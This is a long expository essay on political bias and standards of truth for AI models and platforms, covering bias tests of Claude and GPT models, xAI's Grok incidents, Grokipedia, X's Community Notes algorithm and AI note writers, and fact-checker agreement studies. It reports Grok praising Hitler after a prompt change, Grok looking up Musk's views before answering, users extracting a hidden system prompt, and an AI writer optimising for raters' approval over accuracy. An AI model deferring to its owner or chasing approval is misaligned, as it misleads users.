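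Claude graded its own answers, so it may have favoured them. Anthropic checked by using GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is evidence against crude favouritism, but it doesn't show that the models are better judges than people, because both may have learned to overlook the same things from similar training text. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

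Testing has since become broader. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. OpenAI reported broad improvement in newer models, though a small part of the gain arose because it had judged older models by newer rules. An overall compliance score combines political answers with matters such as writing style and safety, so it gives little information about how models handle contested facts. In October, OpenAI still acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic makes a similar admission and promises to disclose where Claude departs from the company's intentions.

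### Even-handed answers can be wrong

Neither company's bias test checks whether the answers are true. Suppose a tester asks a model for one essay arguing that the 2020 election was stolen and another arguing that it wasn't. A model that invents an impressive statistic for each essay could pass, because the two would be equally detailed and appear equally well supported. A model that invents nothing can cite court rulings and a hand count in the second essay but only refuted allegations in the first, and a grader could mark it down for that difference in evidence.

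The problem also arises when neither side has an absurd position. A typical balanced answer on voter identification laws says that they prevent fraud but stop many eligible people from voting. The evidence for both claims is weak. The legal scholar Justin Levitt looked for voter impersonation in American elections between 2000 and 2014 and found 31 credible incidents among more than a billion ballots. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied elections from 2008 to 2018 and found that strict identification laws had no significant effect on turnout, overall or among racial minorities. The balanced answer therefore misleads people on both sides, but it would score well on a test of even-handedness.

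A model can also be accurate without being even-handed. It might write a polished speech for a supporter of higher taxes and three dull sentences for an opponent, with no false statements in either. The opponent could reasonably complain, but fact-checking would not reveal the unequal treatment.

Anthropic wants both qualities, and its ideals for political topics include factual accuracy. But some of the traits it has trained into Claude could conflict with accuracy. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. When a factual claim has become a sign of party loyalty, as the claim of a stolen election has, a correct answer will sound partisan to many people. A model that tried hard to avoid this would have to give vague answers.

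Both tests would also miss some kinds of slant. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in November 2025, the same month that Grok told users Musk was fitter than LeBron James. Pairs of liberal and conservative requests are a poor way to find favouritism towards the company's owner.

### The slant that users perceive

Outside researchers have mostly found that language models lean left. In 2024, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found that most scored left of centre. But these tests force a model to choose from fixed answers. That same year, Röttger and colleagues showed that models often answer differently when they can reply in their own words, as they do in ordinary use.

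In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan suspicion. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted. They rated xAI's as nearly as slanted, despite Musk's promises.

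The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, people rated them as less slanted, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models. Developers can evidently reduce perceived slant with a simple instruction on questions of value, such as tax or gun policy. On a question of fact, the same instruction could make the answer worse, since more ambivalence about whether the election was stolen would be a mistake. Perceived slant is evidence of whether people will accept a model as fair, and so of its legitimacy, but not of whether its answers are accurate.

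In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) doubt that any developer could satisfy everyone, because training data, design choices and users' questions all introduce political judgements, and people disagree about what neutrality is. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they argue that neutrality can still be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, including presenting all reasonable views, being open about a system's leanings, and making many different models available.

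Each has a drawback. Refusing to answer is neutral in one sense, but it counts as an agenda under OpenAI's rules. Presenting all "reasonable" views requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, which is the problem Estlund faced. The argument does undermine any developer's claim to have simply removed bias from its model. A company can more honestly say what it has chosen and report how its models perform.

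### Grok and its owner

Grok provides the hardest test of the view. Its owner has strong public opinions, and xAI has published its system prompts since May 2025.

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. After the "white genocide" episode in May, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to review changes to them more strictly.

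In early July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompts not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reporters found it almost immediately. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction that day. Four days later it apologised and gave a different cause, a software update that had revived old instructions and had been running for 16 hours. Those included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was replying to.

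xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Users who asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. Simon Willison, a programmer, examined the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI later explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, and so looked up what its company or Musk might have said. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis.

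Musk has also intervened openly. On 10 July, after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he apologised on X for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's. The New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under different versions of its instructions. By 11 July, more than half had moved to the right, mainly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, so even an owner who wants a particular slant can't fully control the result.

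Publication helped people detect and explain some of what happened in the July episodes, but it didn't prevent any of them. Reporters could quote the line about political incorrectness and compare one version of Grok with the next, and Willison could rule out a published instruction as the cause of the searches. But Grok's tendency to look up Musk's views apparently came from training, which a system prompt doesn't reveal. People also couldn't tell from a published prompt that an update had brought back old instructions.

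Publishing prompts also doesn't stop an owner from openly changing the standard for political reasons. That would matter less if customers left over bad standards. Some users surely did, but on 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Large customers buy models for many reasons, and accuracy about politics may be a minor one.

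### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by Grok. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers debate changes on public pages and can overrule one another, but Grokipedia's readers can only suggest corrections, which xAI's software accepts or rejects.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, researchers at Cornell Tech, compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia launched. Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but its articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more. It also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and it cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars dozens of times. Musk's supporters may have a fair argument that Wikipedia's ratings of some newspapers are part of the bias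 they want to escape, but that doesn't justify citing Stormfront.

Grokipedia also weakens the argument that dissatisfied users can leave. When The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, more than a dozen questions in January 2026, the model cited Grokipedia nine times. OpenAI's bias test would not have detected this, because it excluded answers based on web searches. Someone who switched from Grok to ChatGPT to escape xAI's standard could still get some of their facts from Grok.

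## The view that the standard should come from procedures both sides accept

Many people will not trust an official or a company to judge what is true if they think the judge is on the other side. Some thinkers and engineers have therefore looked for a procedure, rather than a judge, that opposing camps would accept before they know whom it will favour.

Companies often agree by contract to settle disputes before three arbitrators. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. A company can accept this panel without thinking it wiser than its own lawyers, as long as the other side didn't pick the panel alone.

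Applied to politically contested facts, the argument is:

1. Camps that disagree about a fact usually distrust each other's experts as well.
2. A ruling that depends on one camp's experts will therefore persuade only that camp.
3. Both camps can accept a procedure in advance if neither controls it and it tends to reach correct answers.
4. The losing side then has a reason to accept the ruling even if it still thinks the ruling is wrong.

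Fairness alone isn't enough for the third step. A coin toss is fair, but no one would use it to find out whether a vaccine works. The philosopher John Rawls called a criminal trial "imperfect procedural justice" because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and even a fair trial can reach the wrong answer. Disputes about facts also have right answers, so a procedure for settling them has to be accurate as well as acceptable to both sides. Estlund defended jury verdicts on both grounds. Psychologists have also found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the process was fair.

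### How Community Notes decides what to show

The largest working example is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, began testing in January 2021. A volunteer writes a short note that corrects a post or adds context and links to a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X uses their ratings to decide whether to show it to everyone.

X at first selected notes by majority rule. In March 2022 it switched to bridging, which selects notes rated well by people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines volunteers' ratings from around the time of the switch and reports less polarisation afterwards.

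The software counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one like this:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a constant, the same for every rating.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously.
- i_n is the note term, which is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

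The software estimates all the numbers together, without being told who is a Republican or a Democrat. It looks for the values that best reproduce millions of past ratings, so two people get similar viewpoints if they have tended to rate notes alike. In the United States the result mostly tracks left and right, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. In the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a technical expert points out that in another country the software might separate a football star's supporters from everyone else.

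X's main model currently approves a note for display only if the note's own term, i_n, is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks, such as a minimum for its helpful ratings minus its unhelpful ones (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour for two weeks before fixing a note's status, so a note can appear and later disappear (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

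### Two notes compared

Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes, 80 from a camp with viewpoint +1 and 20 from a camp with viewpoint −1. Let μ be 0.2, and suppose everyone is equally generous, so i_u is zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger camp | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 75% |
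| Note term, i_n | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Note viewpoint, f_n | 0.50 | 0 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A averages 1 in the larger camp and 0 in the smaller one. To fit these ratings, 0.2 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n must equal 0, which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. Note B averages 0.75 in both camps, so its viewpoint term f_n is 0 and its note term i_n is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Note A would have won under majority rule, but it fails under bridging because its viewpoint accounts for much of its popularity.

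The real software also penalises large values, and penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints. Laprevotte calculates that this is like giving every new note about nine ratings of zero. In the example, the penalties lower Note A's term to about 0.27 and Note B's to about 0.48, so Note B still passes. But if only 20 people had rated Note B, in the same proportions, its term would be about 0.33 and X would not show the note.

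### What the notes achieve

A visible note slows a post's spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts on X for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared posts whose notes X showed with similar posts whose notes it never showed. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only about 12% and 13%, because most people who were going to share the post had done so before the note appeared.

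The notes that X shows on posts take an average of 21.7 hours from writing to approval, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The median is only 6.2 hours, so a minority of very slow notes raises the average. Somebody also has to notice the post and write the note first, and the Oversight Board cites research that puts the average delay from the original post at 65.7 hours.

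Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that introducing the programme significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, perhaps because of the delays in adding notes. This result is compatible with Slaughter and colleagues' finding, since notes can work well on the posts that get them even if most misleading posts get none, or get one too late.

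X showed only about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). The Oversight Board cites a study of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the Southport riots. Only one of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note, and the accounts drew more than 430 million views.

Disagreement is only part of the reason, because some notes attract too few raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition of X's main model except a high enough note term. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified volunteers after the first day.

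Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings provide evidence at least as strong as the ratings of five notes X has already shown, on eight measures of support and opposition. Tested on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes and approved most of the others sooner. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, and 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X showed. In simulations of cheating, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's rule, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes shown, up from 4%.

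Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, criticize the model for giving all raters equal influence after it adjusts for ideology. They propose giving better raters more influence, partly to make manipulation harder.

### Meta's change in 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce volunteer-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based initially on X's published software. Meta had shown posts to fewer people if a fact-checker rated them "false", but a note does not affect a post's reach. Volunteers can also add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

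Users could contest a fact-checking label on their posts, but the Oversight Board found no equivalent for notes, although Meta was considering letting users request more ratings. Meta also refuses to say how many helpful ratings a note needs. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders like Laprevotte can test whether the procedure works as described. Users of Meta's platforms have to trust the company on this, although the procedure was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

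By September 2026 Meta's Community Notes program had 1.4 million American contributors and had published about 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, contrasts this with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, and the comparison favors them a little, because Meta's software copies one fact-check onto every duplicate of a post, while each duplicate needs its own note. This copying is also an advantage of the old system, since false stories often spread as thousands of near-identical posts.

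The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta showed in the month before the vote for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected false claims by politicians, but a note can be rated helpful without checking a fact, and many gave opinions or unneeded context.

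In September 2026 Meta had also begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, without showing them to the public, and had mentioned phasing out fact-checking there. In the Oversight Board's *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the co-chairs urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Their practical reason is that volunteers often cite professional fact-checkers. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers, volunteers may have less to cite.

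### When AI systems write the notes

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement a few months earlier, in which both people and AI systems could write notes but only people could rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work for X's owner, SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that within about a year the number of notes X showed each day had risen by 86%.

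X itself runs one AI system that wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those X showed. The system uses two versions of the Grok model to research posts and draft notes. Before drafting, it estimates which posts are likely to get an approved note and skips many of the others. Other models then discard weak drafts, and the system withdraws a submitted note if the first few ratings suggest it will fail. This saves volunteers' time, since the system's notes received only 22% of all ratings.

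Most of these stages select for raters' approval, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, X trained one of the two Grok versions on what people had previously found helpful. Separate checks of sources should catch some errors, but a writer rewarded for approved notes has little reason to write them for posts on which the camps will never agree. The increase in notes may therefore do little to resolve the hardest disputes.

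An outside experiment gave more modest results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X, and 13% of its notes qualified to be shown, compared with 18% of human notes. Raters judged 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The AI writer usually submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which put it at somewhat of a disadvantage.

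Human raters still make the final decision, but they can choose only among notes already written. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one. The company that instructs Grok therefore drafts much of what volunteers vote on. The Oversight Board worries that AI writers trained on similar data will reason alike and crowd out minority views. Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to allow AI writers.

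### Asking the public how a model should behave

Community Notes applies a procedure to one post at a time. AI developers have instead asked the public about the general rules for their models.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote. The researchers kept statements that won support across the groups and turned them into a constitution for training a model. They dropped proposals that divided the groups, such as putting the common good ahead of individual rights.

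The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic wrote. The researchers trained one small model on each. The models scored about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and showed similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's constitution gave less stereotyped answers in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. This is good evidence that rules written by the public need not make a model worse.

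One of the public's principles was to provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". This leaves the same gap as OpenAI's rule on topics with several perspectives. On the stolen-election claim, being objective could conflict with reflecting all sides, and the participants' votes don't show which they would have put first.

OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, asked just over 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, it used a model to draft possible changes, and its staff adopted some and rejected others, including a looser rule on tailored political content. The survey changed the text of the Model Spec, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models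 trained with and without the changes. Because participants only advised and OpenAI made the decisions, the survey adds less legitimacy than a binding vote would.

Google DeepMind tested a system it called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2024. In each small group, people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements of the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members then criticised it, the first model wrote revised versions, and the members voted on those.

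Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, while the views of people who exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge in the same way. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just restating the majority's view. A further trial with a group selected to represent the British population gave similar results.

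The questions were mostly about policy, where a compromise can be a good outcome, but a compromise on a fact can be wrong. If three members of a group think a vaccine contains microchips and two don't, a statement they can all accept will be less accurate than what the two believe. The researchers acknowledged that their system did no fact-checking.

### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to this whole approach is that people can agree on something false and disagree about something true.

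Shared prejudice can produce false agreement. The Oversight Board warns that two large groups that disagree about everything else may both dislike a third, so a misleading note about the third group gets support from both. X's formula makes this worse because it places everybody on a single line. In India, where political divisions involve religion, caste and language at once, one line can't represent all the disagreements that matter. Experts told the Board that designers could build a version with several lines, which would help only if enough members of the smaller groups took part.

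When one camp rejects a true claim, the procedure produces no ruling. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), written by a supporter of Community Notes since 2022, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The rumour began with screenshots of a news agency's results page taken while the agency was updating it. California's governor, the agency and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. Both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed.

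The wider figures are similar. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the false claims about the midterms that the rating company NewsGuard identified on X carried no note. NewsGuard chose the posts itself, and some may have had no proposed note. But Mündges argues that consensus gives partisans "a veto over notes they don't like", and the Los Angeles case fits that description.

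Defenders can reasonably reply that a missing note isn't a ruling that a post is true, and that platforms can still use fact-checkers for claims that divide raters. The high threshold also gives the visible notes their value, because readers know that people from the other camp approved them. If X lowered it enough for disputed corrections to appear, the losing camp might start to dismiss every note, as it once dismissed fact-checkers. The notes that pass are mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate.

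This defence of notes is strong when they are one tool among several, but weaker if a company abolishes the others, as Meta did with fact-checking in the United States. The absence of a note can also mislead. In experiments published in 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines that had none.

An AI model that stated only what both sides accept would have to stay silent on whether fraud decided the 2020 election. It could be more useful for the two sides to agree in advance on procedures that settle what counts as evidence. Before an election, when nobody knows who will lose, supporters of both parties might agree that a hand count and the courts' rulings should decide who won. A developer could then publish that rule and train its model to follow it. The losing side might still reject the result,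 even though its own supporters had helped choose the test.

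## Whether contested claims can be judged reliably and evenly

People who disagree about who should set the standard of truth often disagree first about how well anyone can judge contested claims. Those who want a law or an official standard assume that competent judges would mostly agree and would treat both sides fairly. Critics suspect that a verdict depends on who gives it. Researchers have tested these beliefs by comparing the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, ordinary people and, more recently, AI models.

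### How often fact-checkers agree

In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared how two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker, rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both. The two usually agreed about obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less often about statements in between.

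*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found a more reassuring result. The researchers used software to match PolitiFact's articles with those of Snopes, a site known for investigating internet rumours, and found 749 claims that both had checked between 2016 and 2022. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 70%. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs and found only one real contradiction.

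They attributed 98 of the differences to the sites' different rating scales, since Snopes has categories such as "miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks. In 57 pairs, the two sites had checked similar but different claims. In 13, Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had called it false, sometimes because PolitiFact published later. In the remaining 59, the sites had focused on different things. For example, both knew that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21% in 2022. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

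Excluding the 57 mismatched pairs, the ratings are identical for 75% of the remaining 692 claims. Agreement rises to 89% if differences in rating scales count as agreement. It approaches 100% only if differences in focus and timing count too, and some of those are arguably real disagreements about what a claim means. Few readers care whether a claim is rated "false" or "mostly false", but the distinction matters much more if a platform deletes posts rated "false" and only labels those rated "mostly false".

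Lim's less favourable result has two likely causes. First, candidates often choose ambiguous words, while Snopes also checks hoaxes and faked pictures, which are easier to judge. Second, Lim compared grades, which Lee and colleagues partly discounted. According to Poynter (2017), PolitiFact objected to how Lim had matched its six grades with the Post's scale of one to four "Pinocchios". Poynter itself called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

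*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to this explanation. The study compared the same two fact-checkers on statements Donald Trump made as president. The Post had tried to check everything he said, so its database included 77% of the statements PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. The two fact-checkers agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false or misleading. The second result is partly due to the data used, because the Post's database contained no statements it had judged true.

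Agreement among fact-checkers also depends on the subject. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Thermometer records can largely answer whether climate change exists, but judging the consequences of the debt depends on economic predictions and on how much risk a country should accept.

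### Whether agreement means accuracy

Fact-checkers could agree with each other and all be wrong. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers wrongly assume political facts are unambiguous. They objected to rating a statement that contains several facts as though it contained only one, and to rating predictions before anyone can know the outcome. They also thought fact-checkers were too quick to see a politician's disagreement with them as a lie.

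Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of their examples came from organisations that didn't check facts regularly, and presented evidence that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. But this evidence came from treating every grade of inaccuracy as the same, which makes agreement easier to find. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth.

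*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, by Nieminen and Sankari (2021), supports part of the original criticism. They examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles. In 279 (33%), PolitiFact had given a single rating to a statement that made several claims. In 92 (11%), it had rated something they considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark. They still thought PolitiFact did well overall, though they didn't examine whether its ratings were correct.

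They propose splitting such statements into separate claims. If a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant, a rating of "half true" doesn't tell readers which part is true. An AI model has even less reason to judge claims together, because it can answer in sentences instead of giving a rating. If a user asks whether voter identification laws prevent fraud without reducing turnout, the model can assess the evidence on each point separately.

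Uscinski's point about shared bias is logically sound and can be tested. If fact-checkers agree mainly because most of them lean left, a group with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals should reach different verdicts.

### Politically balanced crowds

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from Facebook, which its software had flagged for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The researchers also paid 1,128 Americans to rate 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines.

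The three professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and chose three different categories for 9% of articles. When they rated accuracy on a finer scale, the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62, where 1 means their ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was higher for non-political articles (0.69) than for political ones (0.56).

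The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters could see the publisher's name, a group of eight was enough for its average to match the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers matched each other. With 22 people, the correlation between the two averages reached 0.66. Individuals often misjudged headlines, but some of their errors cancelled out in the average.

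This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings and so easier to match. If the three sets of ratings vary by about the same amount, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average would correlate at about 0.57 with a typical fact-checker. That is slightly below the professionals' 0.62, but still impressive for people who spent 36 seconds on each article and did no research.

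The crowd was also less accurate on articles that divided the professionals. Given one article that most fact-checkers rated true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 scored the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, but below 80% for the others. Ordinary people can therefore make fact-checking cheaper and more widely acceptable, but they can't provide a clear answer when experts disagree.

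Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about non-political articles, but a crowd made up only of Democrats did not match the fact-checkers significantly better than a politically balanced crowd did. A critic might take the first result as proof that fact-checkers lean left, but the second makes bias unlikely to be the main reason they agree with each other. The test isn't decisive, because the Democratic half of the balanced crowd may have supplied most of its agreement with the fact-checkers.

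Allen and colleagues' method also depends on conditions that could easily be missing in other settings. They assigned articles to raters at random, so nobody could recruit friends to swing a rating. American Democrats and Republicans are also roughly equal in number. In a country with a small minority, an average would mostly reflect the majority's beliefs, including its false beliefs about the minority.

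### When a neutral rule punishes one side more

Even if judges are accurate, their rulings may go mostly against one side. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a hashtag supporting Trump and half with one supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

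The researchers also looked at the news links these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated them separately. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

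Unequal punishment does not by itself prove bias. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who shares ten fabricated stories, and 20% of one party's supporters do so but only 5% of the other's. The platform will suspend the first party's supporters at four times the rate, even if its staff don't know anyone's politics. David Rand, a misinformation researcher, said the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often.

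MIT Sloan acknowledges that the study doesn't show Twitter was unbiased. To test for bias directly, researchers would need to compare how Twitter treated Trump and Biden supporters who had behaved the same way. They would also need to know why each account was suspended. In January 2021 Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. Many users may therefore have lost their accounts for reasons other than the links they shared.

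Allen and colleagues note that people tend to distrust news publishers they have never heard of, so even a balanced group of raters may be unfair to small or new sites. This would affect conservatives more if they relied more on such sites. Both good and bad sites can publish true and false stories, so a site's rating doesn't establish whether a particular story is true.

A platform's choice of which falsehoods to penalise could be biased even if its moderators apply every rule fairly. For example, if it penalised false claims about election fraud but ignored exaggerated figures for police killings, it could punish mostly conservatives even though its moderators treated every user alike.

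*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed on X between January 2023 and June 2024, rather than using fact-checkers or ratings of news sites. Of the notes that passed X's bridging test, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Volunteers had proposed more notes on Republicans' posts, but those notes were also more likely to pass: 10.4% did, compared with 6.8% of the notes on Democrats' posts.

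Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of posts, so Republicans were not flagged more often simply because they posted more. But the sample did not account for views, and widely seen posts are more likely to get a note. The ratio also depended on how the researchers identified people's politics, falling to 1.7 under one method. Even so, the result is awkward for Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both justified abandoning professional fact-checkers by saying they were biased against conservatives, but the procedure that replaced them also flags conservatives more often.

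Likewise, if an AI model corrects one party's supporters more often than the other's, the count of corrections alone can't show whether the model is slanted or those supporters ask it about more false claims.

### AI fact-checks on X

People on X can reply to a post by asking an AI model whether the post is true, and the model answers publicly within seconds. Most ask Grok, but Perplexity, an AI search service, has also offered this. For their paper *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025.

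One study compared some of Grok's and Perplexity's answers with the verdicts of human fact-checkers. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that programmers can use directly did better than the bot on X. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, put Grok-3's agreement at 57.9%, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. On this evidence, AI models can agree with fact-checkers about as often as fact-checkers agree with each other, but fact-checkers often disagree.

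The two AI systems in *@Grok Is This True?* didn't agree much with each other either, giving the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings 13.6% of the time. Wack and Warren found closer agreement in early 2026, when they took 600 of Grok's verdicts and asked Perplexity to judge the same posts. When Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with Grok on 84% of the posts Grok had called true and 80% of those Grok had called false. But it judged 100 of the 167 posts Grok had rated "mixed" to be accurate. Like human fact-checkers, AI models therefore agree most on clear verdicts and least on intermediate ones.

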